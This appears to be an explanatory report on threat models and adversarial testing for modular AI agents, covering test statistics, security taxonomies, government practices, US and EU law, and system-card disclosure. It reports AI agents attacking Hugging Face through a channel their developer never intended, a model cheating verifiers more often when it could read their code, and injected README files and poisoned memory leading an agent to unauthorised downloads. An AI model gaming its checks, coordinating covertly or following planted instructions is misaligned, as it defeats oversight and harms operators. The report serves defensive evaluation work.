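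| Attack budget | Name of the attacking model; what it could read; 20 texts with 10 episodes each; no lessons carried over from other tests |
| Results by row | Planner: forbidden downloads in 0 of 200 episodes, using 20 texts; over three times the usual steps in 6 of 200; 81 of 100 honest tasks completed |
| Untested rows | Simulator and update |
| Scoring errors | A program checked every command; people read 40 logs and found no missed downloads |
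| Changes that require a retest | New weights, tools, network addresses, memory software or harness |

Exact counts matter because a percentage can leave unclear whether prompts or responses were counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That number is more relevant because a user receives a single response.

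If a language model does the scoring, the record should include its error rates. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge counts, f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts, and α the true success rate. The expected score is tα + f(1 − α), so a tester can estimate the true rate as

α = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

The tester needs t and f for each system separately. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both fail half the time. The judge makes different kinds of error on each, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

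Developers can also compare records from successive versions to check for deterioration. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest running about 100 trials for each type of attack and blocking a new version if its failure rate rises by more than 2 percentage points. But 100 trials are too few to apply that threshold reliably. If the true failure rate stays at 10%, chance variation between two runs of 100 trials would block the new version about 28% of the time. Reducing such false alarms to 5% would take roughly 1,200 trials per version.

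### How should a result affect a release?

The developer should set the threshold for each row before seeing the results. For some failures, such as the policy gaining write access to the verifier, one confirmed case should be enough to stop the release. For others, the decision depends on a rate, and Kaur shows how to calculate how much testing that decision requires.

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the agent's failure rate is 1%, which would be unacceptable, or 0.5%, which would be acceptable. If releasing an unacceptable agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the odds of the higher rate must fall to 1 to 100 before release. That takes 915 independent trials without a failure. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204. The calculation allows for only two possible rates, so it is better for setting a minimum sample size than as a complete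 decision rule.

An attack success rate also differs from an incident rate because it covers only tasks that contain an attack. Suppose the accounting agent handles 20,000 tasks a month, and 20 of them contain a hostile README. A 1.5% attack success rate would then cause an incident about once every three months. A mistake that occurs in 1.5% of all tasks, with no attacker, would cause 300 incidents a month. Attacks are likely to increase if criminals learn that they work.

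A developer can respond to a failed row by repairing the fault or removing the access the attack needs, for instance by releasing the agent without permission to download programs. An untested row should count as unknown, not as a pass. The developer can test it, remove the access, or name the person who accepted the risk.

Clean trials, however many, do not cover a threat that the threat model leaves out. Kaur shows mathematically that a failure rate measured on one set of inputs places no limit on the rate for other inputs unless something connects the two. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a route that OpenAI had not intended to exist. A threat model that listed the agents' isolation as trusted would have had no row for that route, and every test could have passed. Operators therefore need to monitor released agents for unexpected channels, add a row for each one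 they find, and rerun the tests whose results depended on that channel being closed.

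## Do current taxonomies, standards and laws cover the whole loop?

An evaluator may want to check a threat model against a published catalogue to find threats that the tests would otherwise miss. The main catalogues deal with injected text, memory and poisoned training data, but they have little on the verifier and no category for the simulator. Laws are less specific than the catalogues. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU also requires adversarial testing, but none of them prescribes a threat model for the parts of an agent.

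### How the main taxonomies divide an agent

NIST's taxonomy is a government reference work. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes one list for language models and another for agents. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Chu uses a survey of research to divide an agent into seven layers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mark ten attack surfaces on a diagram of an agent and group the routes of entry into eight categories.

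The table shows where each scheme has a category that covers a part of the loop.

| Taxonomy | Planner | Verifier | Simulator | Memory | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 edition | Through prompt injection | No | No | No separate category | Data and model poisoning |
| Chu | Cognitive layer | Only as reward hacking | No | Memory layer | Backdoors, in the foundation layer |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Through prompts and retrieved content | No | No | State and memory | Tampered weights and datasets, under supply chain |
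| OWASP's agent list, December 2025 | Goal hijacking | Partly, under rogue agents | No | Memory and context poisoning | Partly, under supply chain |
| MITRE ATLAS | Through prompt injection | No | No | Context poisoning | Poisoned training data |

A scheme can still cover some attacks on a part marked "no". Text that misleads a language-model judge would count as prompt injection under any of the schemes, but the analyst would first have to think of the judge as a target.

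The gaps probably arise because most of these schemes describe an agent that has already been trained. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's pipeline, the agent plans, selects a tool, runs it and updates its state, meaning its context and memory. No step issues a reward or changes the weights. Their list of adversaries includes outsiders, content providers, suppliers, insiders and compromised services, but not a policy that games its own verifier.

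Chu places reward hacking in the cognitive layer, alongside hijacked plans. The defences for that layer are formally checking plans, auditing the model's reasoning and enforcing rules on behaviour. None of these would repair hidden tests that check only two months of the accounting export.

Vassilev and colleagues published a new draft of the NIST taxonomy, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. In a bulletin, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and announces a separate index for them. The draft's main hierarchy consists of the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories match the adversary, access and timing fields of a threat model well. Evaluators of modular loops could use the comment period to check whether the new index has an entry for each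 part of the loop.

### Can a defence at one layer stop an attack at another?

Chu argues that each layer needs its own defences, and offers a proof. Suppose a defence reads only one kind of data, such as tool results, and an attacker puts hostile content only in a separate kind, such as stored memories. The defence then receives the same input with or without the attack, so it can't detect the attack.

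The last step of the proof doesn't follow, because content placed in one layer can still change what happens in another, and usually has to in order to do harm. The false "date-helper" lesson sits in the accounting agent's memory, but it leads to a download command, and a rule against unlisted addresses would block that command without checking the memory. The proof therefore covers only attacks whose effects never reach the layer being watched. Chu's practical advice to defend several layers is still sound, because a rule on downloads would miss a false lesson about how to calculate tax.

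### Where the survey found few studies

Chu also sorted the 116 surveyed papers into four classes by the delay between an attack and its harm. The harm can occur in the same model call, later in the same session, in a later session, or after a delay not bounded by sessions, as with a backdoor that stays in the weights until it is triggered. Combining these classes with the seven layers gives a grid of 28 cells, which holds 144 entries because some papers fit more than one cell.

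The top three layers are coordination between agents, the supply of tools and models, and governance. The six cells that combine these layers with the two slowest classes contain nine entries (6.3% of the total), compared with about 31 if entries were spread evenly. Seven of the 28 cells contain no published defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of those seven. One cell without a defence covers dormant attacks through supplied tools and models, which is close to the threat in the accounting agent's update row.

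The exact share is less reliable than the general pattern. One person sorted all the papers. Chu describes the rule for ambiguous papers as conservative, but it assigns them to the lower layer and the faster class, which moves papers out of the cells that turned out to be nearly empty. Chu also included 26 recent papers because they addressed sparsely covered topics, which has the opposite effect. In Chu's own checks, the share stayed below 9% under various changes to the sorting.

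The survey can't show how much work exists on simulators. It excluded attacks on models other than language models, so it would have left out the studies of poisoned world models for robots and games.

### Why coverage scores are hard to trust

Several groups have tried to measure the gaps between frameworks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem. Cisco had an interest in finding gaps because it was offering its own framework to fill them, but the table above supports the general point.

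*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks on 193 threats, using a three-point scale. OWASP's agent project ranked first, with 65.3% coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covers the majority of any category, but both statements can't be true if they use the same measure.

The 65.3% is probably an average score of 1.96 divided by the maximum of 3. If the scale starts at 1, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%. The best framework's 1.96 would then be only 48% of the way from 1 to 3, meaning that it covers slightly less than half of the material.

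A generative AI system drafted about 1,700 candidate threats, which Nguyen and colleagues reduced with the help of expert review. The nine resulting categories include memory poisoning, injection and data leakage, but none is devoted to the verifier, the simulator or the training update. A framework could therefore score 100% and still omit much of a modular loop.

Cross-references between catalogues can also mislead. Chu discusses two real incidents that carry the same OWASP label, LLM07, "Insecure Plugin Design". In one, a malicious email tool secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a project file allowed an attacker to run code through GitHub Copilot. The first calls for checking a tool before anyone installs it, and the second for isolating what tools return, so a developer can't tell from the shared label which defence to build.

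That label comes from OWASP's 2023 list. In the 2025 list, LLM07 means system prompt leakage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say they use the 2025 list, but they assign LLM07 to attacks on tools and never use LLM04, which covers data and model poisoning. Their ATLAS column contains codes such as T1059, which belong to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A threat model that cites one of these entries should give its edition and name as well as its number.

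### The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that deal directly with training and evaluation. The agencies wrote them for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour; 4. Check and protect the monitors |
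| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study evidence; 6. Limit and stop unwanted actions |
| Recover | 7. Confirm and improve containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Inform the public |

The first practice is for operators to use infrastructure only once where possible and to limit communication between agents to intended channels. Operators should also map the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, especially any route for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. They should send network traffic through a monitored gateway, ideally with a strict list of permitted addresses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through a route that OpenAI did not intend. The address list would also block the accounting agent from reaching a supplier's server during training.

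This advice is harder to apply to shared memory. If several copies of the accounting agent use one store, a lesson one copy writes is in effect a message to the others. The store is an intended channel, so limiting agents to intended channels would not stop the "date-helper" lesson from spreading. Wiping everything after each task would stop it, but the agent would lose its memory.

The same practice recommends testing the controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. It advises using AI testers only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. It also advises operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which is close to treating the policy as an adversary. However, it sets no attacker strength, number of attempts or pass mark, so either an afternoon of manual testing or thousands of automated attacks could satisfy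 it.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, the accounting policy might try to open the hidden tests when the sandbox blocks it. Recording such attempts would warn the operator before a control fails. But a long training run could produce thousands of them, so the operator would need the severity scores recommended in the second practice.

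More guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with over 400 participants ("SI" is the agencies' abbreviation for "super intelligence"). Future work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clear responsibilities matter for a modular loop because one company may train the starting model, another may run the updates and a third may supply the memory software.

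### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the statute takes account of updates. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and manage the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model.

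Those assessments are a kind of test, but the developer chooses their design. The statute requires the developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but not to hire any. "Catastrophic" refers to a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A leak of one company's customer records by an accounting agent would fall far below that threshold. SB 53 regulates the model's developer, so a business that bought a finished model and added its own planner, verifier and memory would normally have no duties under it.

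The threshold for reporting incidents is also high. SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would probably have to qualify as deception. The agencies' definition of a near-miss would include many more events.

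New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers above the same revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same date. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

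The EU's AI Act goes further on testing. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show they comply. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing risk scenarios and naming the threat actors their security measures are meant to stop. These include outsiders and insiders, and under the code, insider threats include theft or sabotage by the model itself.

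| Law | Does it require a threat model? | Does it require a test? | Does it require a published framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Risk assessments of the developer's own design | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | The developer's framework determines this | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | The developer's framework determines this, with yearly audits from 2028 | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In part, through risk scenarios and named threat actors | Yes, including adversarial testing | The framework goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |

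The EU's list of threat actors comes closest to the adversary field of a threat model. It mainly concerns protecting the AI model from theft and tampering, so a provider could complete it without considering who might corrupt a reward, a simulator or a stored lesson.

The usefulness of Illinois's audits may depend on how specific the frameworks are. If a framework contains only a commitment to "regular testing for prompt injection", an auditor can confirm that tests took place but has no basis for objecting if they used a weak attacker. If the framework also specified the channels, the attacker and the number of attempts, the auditor could check whether the tests matched.

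The state laws rely on incident reporting, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes as a formal notice to a government body. These workshop slides distinguish it from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. If a developer reports to a state agency that agents have found a new way to communicate, other developers won't learn of it through that report alone.

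### What system cards disclose

Developers publish much of their test evidence in system cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers prompt injection in enough detail to fill in several fields. The adversary is an outsider whose text reaches the agent during a task, and the budget is the number of attempts, which the card reports for each test.

An outside reader still couldn't reproduce the results from these figures. The success rate in the coding tests depended heavily on which attacker Anthropic used, so a different rate from another attacker would neither confirm nor contradict the card. To repeat the test, the reader would need the scenarios, the trained attacker, and the classifier that passed some requests to an older model.

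Dehghantanha and Homayoun say a report should include the details others need to replicate it, such as the random seeds, the agent's version and tools, and hashes of its prompts and policies. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. They also recommend publishing the attack prompts and the software that runs the tests.

The card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows another difficulty. An operator deciding whether to use the model for accounting would need to know which malicious instructions it is more likely to follow than its predecessors were, and through which channel those instructions arrive.

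Injection rates are mainly useful for the planner row of the accounting agent's threat model. They don't measure how a model would behave after training with a corrupted simulator or a planted habit. For the verifier, Anthropic has disclosed roughly what share of its training environments it flagged, but outsiders can't check that figure without access to the environments.

### Should there be a common standard?

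The strongest practical reason for a standard is that it would make results comparable. Opus 5's two scores on the Gray Swan benchmark, for example, came from different versions of the test. Such differences would be obvious if a standard required every reported rate to include the test version, the attacker and the number of attempts. A standard could also enforce simple rules, such as Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule that a system under test must never grade itself.

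A standard table would also make omissions visible. In a free-form report, a developer can leave out the simulator without anyone noticing. If the table has a row for the simulator, the developer has to give a result, write "untested" or explain why the agent has no simulator.

Vassilev, presenting the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, said the benefits of its new index include letting people cite individual attacks precisely and letting companies build products that check compliance. Such a checklist can hide weak testing. Software can easily confirm that a developer has filed a document for every entry, but it is much harder to confirm that each test used a capable attacker, and weak attackers produce the most reassuring figures.

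Another objection is that a standard could fix the list of threats too early. A standard list of tests from April 2026 would probably have omitted attacks that build up across sessions, because Chu found no benchmark for them. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. If no fixed set of protections can be complete, a standard needs regular new editions and a way to add threats between them. The objection applies less to standardising the format of a threat model, because the six fields can describe attacks that nobody had thought of when the standard was written.

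Version 0.5 of the OWASP draft on scoring agentic risks suggests that the different catalogues could converge. It lists Vassilev and staff from Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and CISA.

Disclosure is the most serious concern for verifiers. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 cheated the repaired verifiers about five times as often when it could read their code. Publishing a verifier's code could therefore help the next model exploit it, especially if the code enters that model's training data. The same applies to publishing attack prompts that still work.

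Most of the six fields carry much less risk. An attacker gains little from learning that a developer tested 20 README texts with 10 episodes each. An "untested" row could point attackers to a weakness, so a developer might delay publishing it until a repair is ready, provided an auditor can see it in the meantime. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

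A developer could publish the completed table and a hash of the full test files, but give the files only to an auditor. The auditor could then confirm that the developer had not replaced the tests after seeing the results. The public would still have to trust the auditor's judgement of whether the tests were strong enough.
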